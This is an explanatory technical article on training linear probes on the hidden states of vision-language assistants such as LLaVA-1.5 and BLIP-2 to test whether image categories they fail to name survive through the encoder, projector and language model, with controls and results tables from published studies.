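# Probing the hidden states of vision-language assistants for categories they fail to name

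## What happens between the image and the assistant's answer?

A vision-language assistant is a model that takes an image and text as input and writes a text answer. Examples include LLaVA, developed by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about them. One of the simplest questions to ask is what kind of thing a picture shows, such as the species of a bird, the breed of a dog or the model of an aircraft.

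Vision-language assistants often fail to name the specific category of what an image shows, either naming a similar category or giving only a general one, such as "a dog". Researchers can often still recover the right category by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. For some models and datasets, the probe picks the right category several times as often as the assistant names it.

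Some researchers conclude that the assistant recognizes the category and only fails to name it. Others have found that information is lost between the image and the answer. A successful probe also does not by itself show that the assistant uses the information the probe detects.

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient model to follow because its design is simple, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, and researchers have probed it extensively, though newer assistants far outperform it. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from an existing vision encoder, an existing language model and a small network that connects them, called the projector. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a guinea pig and asks, "What type of object is in this photo?"

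### From pixels to visual tokens

The vision encoder turns the photograph into numbers. It comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24, or 576, patches, each 14 by 14 pixels (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Each patch becomes a vector, an ordered list of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then updates all the vectors in 24 successive layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every vector take in information from the others, so the vector for a patch of fur can also carry information about the ear next to it and the animal as a whole. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer, according to Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*.

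The language model cannot use these vectors as they are. It works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, and before LLaVA's training it had only ever received vectors that stood for pieces of text. The projector bridges the difference. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, write it as

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is one patch vector. The matrix W₁ turns its 1,024 numbers into 4,096, and b₁ shifts the result. The function φ, known as GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero; without it the two matrices would collapse into one. W₂ then mixes the 4,096 numbers with one another, and b₂ shifts them again. This comes to about 21 million weights, against roughly seven billion in the language model.

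The projector applies the same weights to every patch separately, so it cannot compare one patch with another. Any combining of ear, fur and body shape has to happen in the encoder before it or in the language model after it. The projector outputs 576 visual tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the language model handles as if they were words.

Liu and colleagues first trained the projector on 558,000 image-caption pairs while keeping the encoder and the language model fixed. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Neither stage specifically taught classification, so the model learned to attach names to pictures only as far as those names appeared in the captions and answers.

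### From visual tokens to a word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Vicuna-7B v1.5, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. (Hugging Face's converted copy of LLaVA lists 32,064 because it adds an image placeholder and some padding.) A lookup table supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token of the user's question, and the software places the visual tokens in the same sequence. For their experiments in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) put a marker for the user's turn first, then the 576 visual tokens, then the question, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The sequence is a little over 600 vectors long.

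The language model passes this sequence through 32 layers, each of which updates every vector. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. A single photograph and question produce roughly 20,000 hidden states, so a researcher who wants to know whether any of them encode "guinea pig" has to choose which ones to examine.

The order of the sequence matters for that decision because each position in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The visual tokens come before the question, so their hidden states are the same whatever the user asks. Only the positions at the very end can draw on both the whole image and the whole question, and the answer starts from the last of these. For the assistant to say "guinea pig", information about the animal has to move from the visual tokens to the position where the model produces the word, somewhere in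 those 32 layers.

The last step turns a hidden state into a word. The unembedding matrix has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, write the score of a token t as

z_t = w_t · h

where h is the hidden state at the last position after the last layer and w_t is the token's row. The dot means that the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the 32,000 scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues evaluated LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, in which the token with the highest score always becomes the next piece of the answer. The model adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

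Two details complicate this for category names. A name often takes several tokens, so the model has to get the first one right before it can produce the rest. And unless the user asks for a single word, LLaVA tends to reply in full sentences, so it may write "The object in the photo is a" before the category. De Senneville and colleagues accurately describe the language model as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. It has 32,000 classes, of which very few are names of animals and many are ways to begin a sentence.

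### How CLIP classifies the same photograph

CLIP, the source of LLaVA's vision encoder, can also name the animal, but in a different way. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text. The training pushed each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch.

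To classify a photograph, CLIP reduces it to one vector of 768 numbers. The experimenter puts each class name in a sentence, such as "A photo of a guinea pig.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector of the same length. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector, which measures how closely their directions match, and assigns the image to the class with the highest similarity. The sentence around the name helps clarify its meaning. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which refers to a dog breed in a dataset of pets, but which a text encoder without context could just as easily interpret as an athlete.

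CLIP's procedure resembles the last step in LLaVA, since both compare one vector with a list of others and take the best match. CLIP's list contains only the candidates that the experimenter chose. Each entry represents a complete class name, and CLIP was trained to match image vectors with text vectors of this kind. LLaVA's list instead has an entry for every text fragment the model can write.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B what type of object was in each photo, gave it no list of classes, and counted an answer as correct if the text contained the right label. It was correct for 22.8% of the images. The CLIP model that serves as its vision encoder, choosing among the 1,000 class names, was correct for 74.8%. (Radford and colleagues report 76.2% for the same model, because they averaged over 80 wordings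 of the sentence where Zhang and colleagues used one.)

LLaVA can give an answer that is true but too general to score, such as "a rodent", whereas CLIP can only choose from a list of 1,000 names. LLaVA can also lose points for using a different name for the same thing, but when Zhang and colleagues accepted synonyms, its score rose only to 24.6%. Giving it a list helped much more. All 1,000 names would have exceeded the length of text LLaVA accepts, so for each image the researchers drew 100 names that included the right one. When both models chose from the same names, LLaVA-1.5-7B was correct for 46.6% of the images and CLIP for 92.7%. The freedom to answer anything therefore accounts for part of the original difference, but a large gap remains. The comparison is still not perfectly even, since LLaVA has to process a long list inside its prompt, while CLIP scores each name on its own.

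### Three places where a category can go missing

Suppose that LLaVA answers "a hamster". The error could have arisen at any of three places.

The encoder may never have separated the two animals. If guinea pigs and hamsters produce nearly identical patch vectors, no later part of the model can tell them apart. CLIP's score of 74.8% makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the errors on ImageNet, although the score comes from CLIP's single image vector and LLaVA receives the patch vectors instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that the patch vectors must hold at least as much information, because CLIP's last layer computes the image vector from them. This argument is good but not conclusive, because that layer also uses an earlier version of the image vector, which LLaVA-1.5 discards. CLIP's score can also understate how well its encoder separates categories. On most of the datasets that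 Radford and colleagues tried, a classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors scored 10 to 25 points higher than matching the vectors to class names did, so CLIP, too, often fails to turn what its vectors contain into the right name.

The projector or the language model may have discarded the difference between the two rodents, which would be a failure of transmission. The projector's output is four times as wide as its input, so it has room for everything the encoder supplies. But the projector was trained to help produce captions and answers, and if these rarely depended on telling one rodent from another, training would not have kept it from mapping the two to almost the same place. The language model's layers could later blur the difference in the same way.

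The difference may also survive without leading to the right name, which is a failure of naming. If each animal's name is a single token, the score of "guinea pig" minus the score of "hamster" is (w_guinea pig − w_hamster) · h, so only one direction in the space of hidden states decides which name ranks higher. Photographs of guinea pigs and hamsters could produce hidden states that lie far apart along other directions, and the model would still rank the two names in the same order for both. A classifier with its own weights could separate them easily. Failures of naming also include cases where the category is present in the hidden states of the visual tokens but never reaches the position from which the model writes its answer.

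The assistant answers "hamster" in all three cases, so answer accuracy, the share of images whose category the model names correctly in its text, cannot distinguish them, even though they have different remedies. A failure of seeing calls for a better encoder or a sharper image. A failure of transmission calls for a different projector or different training of the layers after it. A failure of naming may call only for more training text that contains the right names.

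Answer accuracy also depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. The clearest example in the results of Zhang and colleagues is Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 kinds of car whose labels include details such as the model and year. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave the full label for 0.1% of the images without a list of possible labels and for 58.2% with one. Its ability to see cars was the same both times, so without the list the score mostly measured whether the model happened to phrase its answer as the dataset does.

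Researchers therefore examine the numbers the model computes between the image and the answer. They can train a linear probe, a single-layer classifier, on the encoder's output, on the visual tokens and on the hidden states of any layer to find where the category stops being readable. Another technique, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the model, as if it were the last one, to show which words that state is closest to. In one example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the visual tokens that cover a plate yield nothing informative in the early layers and give "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards, whereas those for a hat and a bowl give the right noun almost from the start. Such readings show that information is available, but de Senneville and colleagues caution that the model may not use the direction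 from which a probe can read a concept.

Zhang and colleagues could vary the prompts they sent to GPT-4 Turbo and count its right answers, but OpenAI does not let outsiders read the model's hidden states. So they had to run the tests that could separate seeing, transmission and naming on two open models, LLaVA and BLIP-2.

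## How is a category probe built, and what can its score show?

To build a category probe, a researcher trains a small classifier on an assistant's hidden states without changing the assistant. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the method to image-recognition networks and compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Unlike a thermometer, a probe has to learn its categories from labelled images, which makes its score harder to interpret.

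### Building the probe

To test whether the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B separate the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a researcher runs each photograph through the model with the same question and records the hidden states of one of the 32 layers. Each layer produces more than 600 hidden states per photograph, so the researcher must also choose which positions to use. Two common choices are the last position in the prompt, because the model starts its answer there, and the positions of the visual tokens.

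If the probe uses more than one position, the researcher has to reduce many vectors to one, which is called pooling. The usual method is to average them:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Without pooling, the 576 visual tokens of one layer would give the probe about 2.4 million input numbers. A probe for 1,000 classes would then need about 2.4 billion weights, a third as many as the whole language model has. Alain and Bengio had the same problem with an image network whose first layers output a few million numbers each, so a single probe on one of those layers could take up several gigabytes. They suggested averaging over image positions or keeping a fixed random subset of the numbers.

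However, averaging gives small objects little weight. A bird that covers 20 of the 576 patches contributes only 3.5% of the average, and the rest is sky and branches. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) compared four inputs at every layer of three assistants: the average of the image tokens, the average of the text tokens, the average of all tokens, and the last token alone. The last token usually gave the best probes, while the averaged image tokens mostly stayed close to chance. The researchers suggest that averaging may have diluted the relevant details, or that the cause is the image coming before the question. The second explanation is especially plausible for their tasks, which were yes-or-no questions about documents and simple images, such as "Is the background black?", because the right label depended on a question that the image tokens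 could not attend to. A category does not depend on the question, so their result is not a reason to expect averaged image tokens to fail at category probing.

The researcher then standardises each of the vectors' 4,096 dimensions by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Dimensions of a hidden state can differ widely in scale, and without this step the penalty on large weights, described below, would affect some dimensions much more than others. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training images only, so that no information about the test images enters the probe. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Structured but Silent*, a study of text-only language models.

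The probe itself is one line of mathematics:

p(class | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row of 4,096 weights for each class, and b holds one offset per class. For 1,000 classes, the probe has about 4.1 million parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct class) over the training images. Researchers usually add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages the probe from relying heavily on accidental details. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

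The probe's formula has the same form as the assistant's last step. Training shaped the assistant's 32,000 rows of weights for writing text, whereas the researcher fitted the probe's 1,000 rows to labelled photographs. A probe on the last hidden state therefore estimates how well the assistant could sort the images from that same state if it had different rows.

Good performance on the training images means almost nothing. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on 500 photographs to tell 15 bird species apart. Such a probe has 61,455 parameters when the hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, or more than 120 for each photograph. When there are more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit every example perfectly, even if the labels are random. Probe accuracy is therefore the share of correct predictions on images held out of training.

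A study also needs a third set of images, the validation set, for choosing the layer and the penalty strength. If a researcher instead tests all 32 layers on the same 400 images and reports the best score, that score is likely to be too high. At an accuracy of 50%, chance typically moves each score by about 2.5 points, so the best of 32 equally good layers could look up to five points better than it is. The bias is usually smaller, because the scores of neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together. Choo and colleagues avoided it by choosing layers on 160 validation queries before scoring the probes on 920 others. Kawasaki and colleagues define their gap as the highest probe accuracy across all layers minus the accuracy of the answers. Since their test sets contain between 6,000 and 10,000 items, this probably inflates the gap by no more than about a point.

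### Controls for what the probe learned by itself

Instead of a thermometer, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. The paper introduces control tasks to measure that skill separately.

Hewitt and Liang's probes labelled each word in a text with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can solve this task only by identifying the word from the hidden state and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%.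 Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The extra layer raised the real score by only 0.1 points but the control score by 21.6, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's probe was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer's probe relied more on recognising individual words. A half-point difference in accuracy between two layers of an assistant would be equally weak evidence that one represents the category better.

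Their control does not carry over directly to photographs. The word "dog" appears in both the training text and the test text, so a probe can score well by memorising its tag. A photograph normally appears only once, so if a researcher shuffles the labels among photographs, no probe of any size can predict them for new images. Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the labels of 15 dog breeds when probing LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5. Their probes scored between 4.7% and 6.1%, where guessing gives 6.7%. This result rules out some mistakes, such as testing a probe on its own training images. But the low scores were otherwise guaranteed, so they tell us little about whether the real probe relied on a shortcut.

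A more demanding control must involve a shortcut that the training and test images share. For birds, the obvious candidate is the background, since a hidden state may encode the sea as well as the albatross. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a model, also from text-only research. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only what position predicts about the label. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B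 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A researcher could adapt the second control to birds by shuffling species names among photographs with the same kind of background.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a hidden state cannot contain the answer to a random task. Its own type of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that the probe was selective. The objection seems right to me in one sense, because a state that identifies a word also determines any fixed label for that word, even an arbitrary one.

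*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure: the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A complicated probe needs more bits than a simple one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check on probe accuracy.

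Another control replaces the trained network with an untrained one. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through layers with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang likewise got 96.3% accuracy on grammatical tags from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. For an assistant, the matching control would keep the trained vision encoder and put random weights in the language model. A probe could still score well, since the encoder already largely separates the categories. A high score in the middle of the language model may therefore show only that information about the category reached those layers.

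Researchers can also train a classifier on something much simpler than a hidden state, as a baseline. Choo and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of language models reveal if a user's request calls for outside information, some processing of that information, or a change in the world such as a booking. Their probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right for 94.02% of the requests. But a classifier that only counted short sequences of words and letters reached 85.98%, so most of the probe's success required no language model. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.45% and the best of the simple classifiers to 38.64%. This larger gap is better evidence that the hidden states contain more than the surface wording. For photographs, a classifier trained on colours alone could serve as the baseline.

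### Information can only shrink, but readability can grow

Whether a hidden state contains the category and whether a linear probe can read it are different questions. Information theory makes the difference precise. The mutual information between the category C and a hidden state h is

I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h)

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the category before one looks at the state and H(C | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For 1,000 equally common categories, H(C) is about 10 bits. A state that settles the category carries all 10 bits, and a state unrelated to the category carries none.

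By the data-processing inequality, a quantity computed entirely from another cannot contain more information about the category than its source does. The projector computes the visual tokens from the encoder's patch vectors, and when the question is fixed, the language model computes its layers from those tokens. The visual tokens therefore cannot hold more information about the category than the patch vectors do, and no layer of the language model can hold more than the visual tokens do.

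The question has to stay fixed because its text can reveal information about the category. When Zhang and colleagues offered LLaVA 100 names that always included the right one, the list alone narrowed 1,000 categories to 100, which provided about 3.3 bits. The inequality also applies only to a layer as a whole, not to each position in it. The last position starts with no information about the image and gains some as attention copies it from the visual tokens, so the information there can increase with depth, but never above what the visual tokens contained.

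A category can become easier for a linear probe to read in later layers, even though the pixels contain all the information the network ever receives. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the images wrong, while a probe after the last block of layers got 31% wrong. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion next to the same file printed as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

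Readability can also fall again in later layers. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that linear probes on a speech model recovered the most information about the spoken word from the middle layers. A much more powerful probe, made of all the remaining layers of the network and retrained for the task, recovered more information, and the peak in the middle became less pronounced. Much of what the linear probe missed in the early layers was there in a form it could not use.

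Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that extracts the information, because a probe cannot extract what is not there. They acknowledge that, under a mild assumption, a language model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, so a probe that measured only information could never show that the model had achieved anything. The same applies to photographs, because their pixels already contain the information about the category.

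The choice of probe thus depends on the question. A researcher should use the strongest probe available to test whether the projector destroyed the difference between two rodents. There is good reason to use a linear probe to test whether the assistant could have named the animal from its final hidden state, since the model's own last step is linear. This reason is weaker for earlier layers, which are followed by many nonlinear steps.

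In either case, success and failure carry different weight. The held-out cross-entropy of a probe gives a lower bound on the information in the state:

I(C; h) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy

If the probe's cross-entropy is 2 bits and H(C) is 10, the state contains at least 8 bits about the category. A poor score doesn't put an upper bound on that information, because a better probe might have done better. Accuracy is a coarser measure, since a prediction that gives the right class a probability of 34% and two others 33% each counts the same as one that gives the right class 99%. Researchers use accuracy anyway, partly because they can compare it with the accuracy of the assistant's answers.

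Neither measure shows that the assistant uses the information. Finding that out requires intervening on the hidden states. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) therefore combines probes with a test that corrupts the states and records whether the answers change.

### Why the probe and the answer take different tests

The probe-answer gap is the difference between two accuracies measured under different conditions. The probe is trained on labelled images from the dataset it is tested on, so it can learn the annotators' conventions, the typical backgrounds and the relative frequency of the classes. Like CLIP, it also chooses from a closed list. The assistant usually gets no labelled examples and writes free text, which a program then compares with the label.

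The comparison program introduces errors of its own. Chandhok and colleagues looked for the class name that best matched the assistant's reply, ignoring capitalization and punctuation and allowing approximate matches. This can be too lenient. Their 15 dog breeds include only one terrier, so a reply of "terrier" could count as "toy terrier" even if the model had not identified the breed.

The choice of test items can also bias the comparison. To avoid trivial cases, Kawasaki and colleagues kept only items that a small assistant, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had answered wrongly, which removed 78% of the candidates. One of the three assistants they then tested was a larger model from the same family, which is likely to share some of the small model's mistakes. The selection disadvantaged the answers but not, at least directly, the probes, so the gap between the two is probably larger than it would be on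 ordinary items.

Several changes make the comparison fairer:

- Train the same probe on the encoder's features, the projector's output and the language model's hidden states. Chandhok and colleagues did this with averaged vectors. All the probes then have the same labels and the same closed list, so a drop from one stage to the next cannot come from unequal supervision. It can still come from the averaging, or from the different widths of the vectors.
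- Give the assistant the same options as the probe. Chandhok and colleagues listed all 15 classes in the prompt and, for the LLaVA models, asked for an answer in one word. To check that the list did not give the answers away, they also put the questions to Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, without any image. It scored 11.6% on dogs and 7.7% on birds, not far above chance.
- Put labelled examples in the prompt. Choo and colleagues gave their language models four, although the probes had 1,600. With images this quickly becomes impractical. One example photograph for each of 15 breeds would add 8,640 visual tokens to LLaVA-1.5's prompt, more than twice the length it accepts.

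None of these makes the tests equal. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured their gap with one prompt and one way of scoring replies, so a different prompt or further training might still get the models to give correct labels where they had failed.

### Which images make up the gap?

Even when the comparison is fair, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the assistant's doesn't show exactly how many images the probe gets right and the assistant fails to name. Suppose the probe is right on 80 of 100 images and the assistant's answer is right on 50. Both are right on at most 50 images, and on at least 30, because 80 and 50 add up to 30 more than 100. The probe alone is therefore right on 30 to 50 images, and the answer alone on 0 to 20.

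The gap is 30 points at both extremes, but the assistants are very different. If the answer is never right when the probe is wrong, the probe is right on every image the assistant names correctly, plus 30 more. At the other extreme, the assistant correctly names the category in 20 images that the probe gets wrong, perhaps because it reads a name on a sign or label in the picture.

A researcher can settle the matter by running the probe and the assistant on the same held-out images and counting all four outcomes. Choo and colleagues did so for Llama 3.1 8B on their 920 text requests. The probe got 94.02% right and the model's own classification 68.04%, a gap of 26 points. They report the two cases where only one was right, and the others follow by subtraction:

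| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | about 64.4% | 29.6% |
| **Probe wrong** | 3.6% | about 2.4% |

The breakdown gives a more informative number, the probe's accuracy when the model's answer is wrong. Here it is about 92% (29.6 out of 32.0), nearly as high as the roughly 95% when the answer is right. If the probe had been much less accurate on the requests the model misclassified, there would be much weaker evidence that the hidden states contain category information the model doesn't express.

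Choo and colleagues also resampled their test data 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of the gap, and got a 95% confidence interval of 23.37 to 28.59 points. For most of the data they resampled whole groups of related requests, because requests about the same scenario are not independent evidence. Several photographs of one animal are not independent either, and a researcher who treats them as separate cases will report a gap that looks more certain than it is.

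## Does the category survive to the last layer of the language model?

Two research groups trained probes on the last layer of the same assistant, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and came to opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues' probe identified the correct ImageNet category out of 1,000 for 77.1% of the images, and they concluded that the language model largely preserves the information needed for classification. Chandhok and colleagues' probe identified the correct dog breed for 25.9% of the images, with only 15 breeds to choose from, and they concluded that the language model loses this information.

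If Zhang and colleagues are right, the failure is mainly one of naming. If Chandhok and colleagues are right, it is one of transmission.

### A modest loss on ImageNet, flowers and cars

Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA each photograph with the question "What type of object is in this photo?" and no list of categories. They took the hidden states after the last layer and either averaged them over all visual and text tokens or kept only the last token's. They trained linear probes on these vectors for 500 passes over the training images. For comparison, they trained another probe on the output of LLaVA's vision encoder.

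They did the same with BLIP-2, a Salesforce assistant with a smaller language model (2.7 billion weights) and a different vision encoder. Besides ImageNet, they used Stanford Cars, Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower) and Caltech101 (101 mostly ordinary kinds of object). The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Assistant | Dataset | Encoder probe | Last layer, all positions averaged | Last layer, last position | Text answer, no list |
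|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ImageNet | 85.2 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 22.8 |
| | Flowers102 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 5.9 |
| | Stanford Cars | 91.5 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| | Caltech101 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 47.1 |
| BLIP-2 | ImageNet | 86.5 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 25.3 |
| | Flowers102 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 27.0 |
| | Stanford Cars | 94.3 | 92.6 | 91.0 | 0.0 |
| | Caltech101 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.9 |

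Probes on the last layer are less accurate than probes on the encoder, but much closer to them than to the assistant's answers. On ImageNet, the error rate rises by over 50%, from 14.8% for the encoder probe to 22.9% for the probe on LLaVA's last layer. On cars it doubles, from 8.5% to 17.2%, and on Caltech101 it hardly changes. The category is therefore mostly preserved, with the largest losses on ImageNet and cars, where there are more categories to confuse. BLIP-2 loses less than LLaVA on three of the four datasets.

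Zhang and colleagues did not probe the projector's output, so the errors that appear between the encoder and the last layer could come from the projector, the language model or both. A linear probe also cannot show whether the information behind the missing eight points on ImageNet has disappeared or become harder to read. The researchers report each probe's best validation accuracy during training, which slightly inflates the scores. The effect should be small, because each dataset has more than 4,000 validation images, and it applies to the encoder probes too.

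Using LLaVA and Flowers102, they also trained probes on single positions of the last layer:

| Position | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First position, before the image | 0.7 |
| Five positions among the visual tokens | 17.1 to 25.8 |
| Position 600, in the text after the image | 52.9 |
| Third from last | 84.0 |
| Second from last | 85.8 |
| Last | 94.5 |
| Average of all positions | 96.2 |

The first position works as a check because it can't attend to the image, and its probe does no better than guessing among the 102 flower categories. A low score at a single visual token isn't surprising, since the token starts from one small patch, such as part of a petal. Accuracy is much higher near the end of the prompt, where the positions can attend to the whole image. Zhang and colleagues leave the reason for the pattern to future research.

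The probe's score at the last position is better evidence about naming than its score on the averaged vector. The answer starts at the last position, and no later step uses the last layer's hidden states at the visual tokens, so the averaged vector could contain category information that has no influence on the answer. At the last position, the probe still identifies 94.5% of the flowers, but LLaVA names 5.9% of them.

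### Letting the assistant choose from the same list

The probe has an advantage because it chooses from a closed list of categories. Zhang and colleagues reduced this advantage by scoring answers instead of letting the model write them. For each class name, they computed the probability that the model would write it after the question, and they took the most probable name as the answer. The model thus chose among the same 1,000 categories as the probe, without a long list in its prompt.

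Category names differ in length, so the scores of their tokens have to be combined. Adding the scores raised LLaVA's accuracy on ImageNet from 22.8% to 34.8%, and averaging them raised it to 35.3%. Neither method is better in general. Adding was 8.5 points better on cars, and for BLIP-2 it was better on all four datasets.

Another problem is that the language model finds some names more probable than others whatever the image shows. To correct for this, the researchers used a technique called classifier-free guidance, which gives each name the score

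t · p(name | image, question) + (1 − t) · p(name | question)

The model assigns the second probability to the name without seeing the image. If t is 2, the score is twice the probability with the image minus the probability without it, so a name that is probable only because it is a common phrase loses its advantage. The researchers tried several values of t. With guidance, LLaVA reached 47.6% on ImageNet, its best result without further training.

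LLaVA never wrote a full car label when it answered freely, but scoring with guidance picked the right label among 196 for 48.8% of the images. The scores come from the model's own unembedding matrix, so this evidence doesn't depend on a trained probe. Some of the information missing from the free answers is therefore available at the model's last step.

Scoring requires a separate computation for every name and every image, so on ImageNet it is about 1,000 times slower than generating a normal answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored only 1,000 random images from each dataset, though they did not have to limit the probes this way. With that sample size, the 47.6% has a margin of error of about three points.

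As with the 80 and 50 images in the earlier example, the accuracies of the probe and of the scoring put bounds on the share of images that only the probe gets right:

| Dataset | Last-layer probe (%) | Best answer scoring (%) | Only the probe is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.1 | 47.6 | 29.5 to 52.4 |
| Flowers102 | 96.2 | 26.8 | 69.4 to 73.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 82.8 | 48.8 | 34.0 to 51.2 |
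| Caltech101 | 97.3 | 85.6 | 11.7 to 14.4 |

The range is wide for ImageNet because the probe makes many errors, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the scoring is right on the images the probe gets wrong. Even at the lower bound, the probe, a linear classifier, finds the right category in the last layer for about three in ten ImageNet photographs where the model's own scores rank another name higher, give or take the margin of error. However, the probe was trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs, whereas the scoring had no such training.

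### A steep drop on dog breeds and birds

Chandhok and colleagues followed the category through more stages, probing averaged vectors from the encoder, the projector and the language model. They tested fine-grained categories with 15 breeds from Stanford Dogs and 15 species from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. For coarse-grained categories, such as "bus" and "horse", they used 15 classes each from Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs, and PaintSkills, a dataset of synthetic scenes.

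The last column shows how often the text answer was right when the prompt listed the 15 options.

| Assistant | Dataset | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language model probe | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Stanford Dogs | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| | CUB | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| | Pascal VOC | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| | PaintSkills | 99.2 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
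| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Stanford Dogs | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| | CUB | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| BLIP-2 | Stanford Dogs | 93.6 | 92.0 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| | CUB | 92.0 | 93.2 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Stanford Dogs | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| | CUB | 92.2 | 94.0 | 60.7 | 13.0 |

(InstructBLIP is a version of BLIP-2 with additional training to follow instructions.)

For dog breeds, LLaVA-1.5 loses three points between the encoder and the projector's output, then another 63 in the language model. The drop in the language model is 53 points for birds but only about five for coarse-grained categories. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder and projector work well and that the problem lies in the language model's output. They suspect that the projector and language model were jointly trained on too few fine-grained examples, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 instruction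 examples were about dog breeds.

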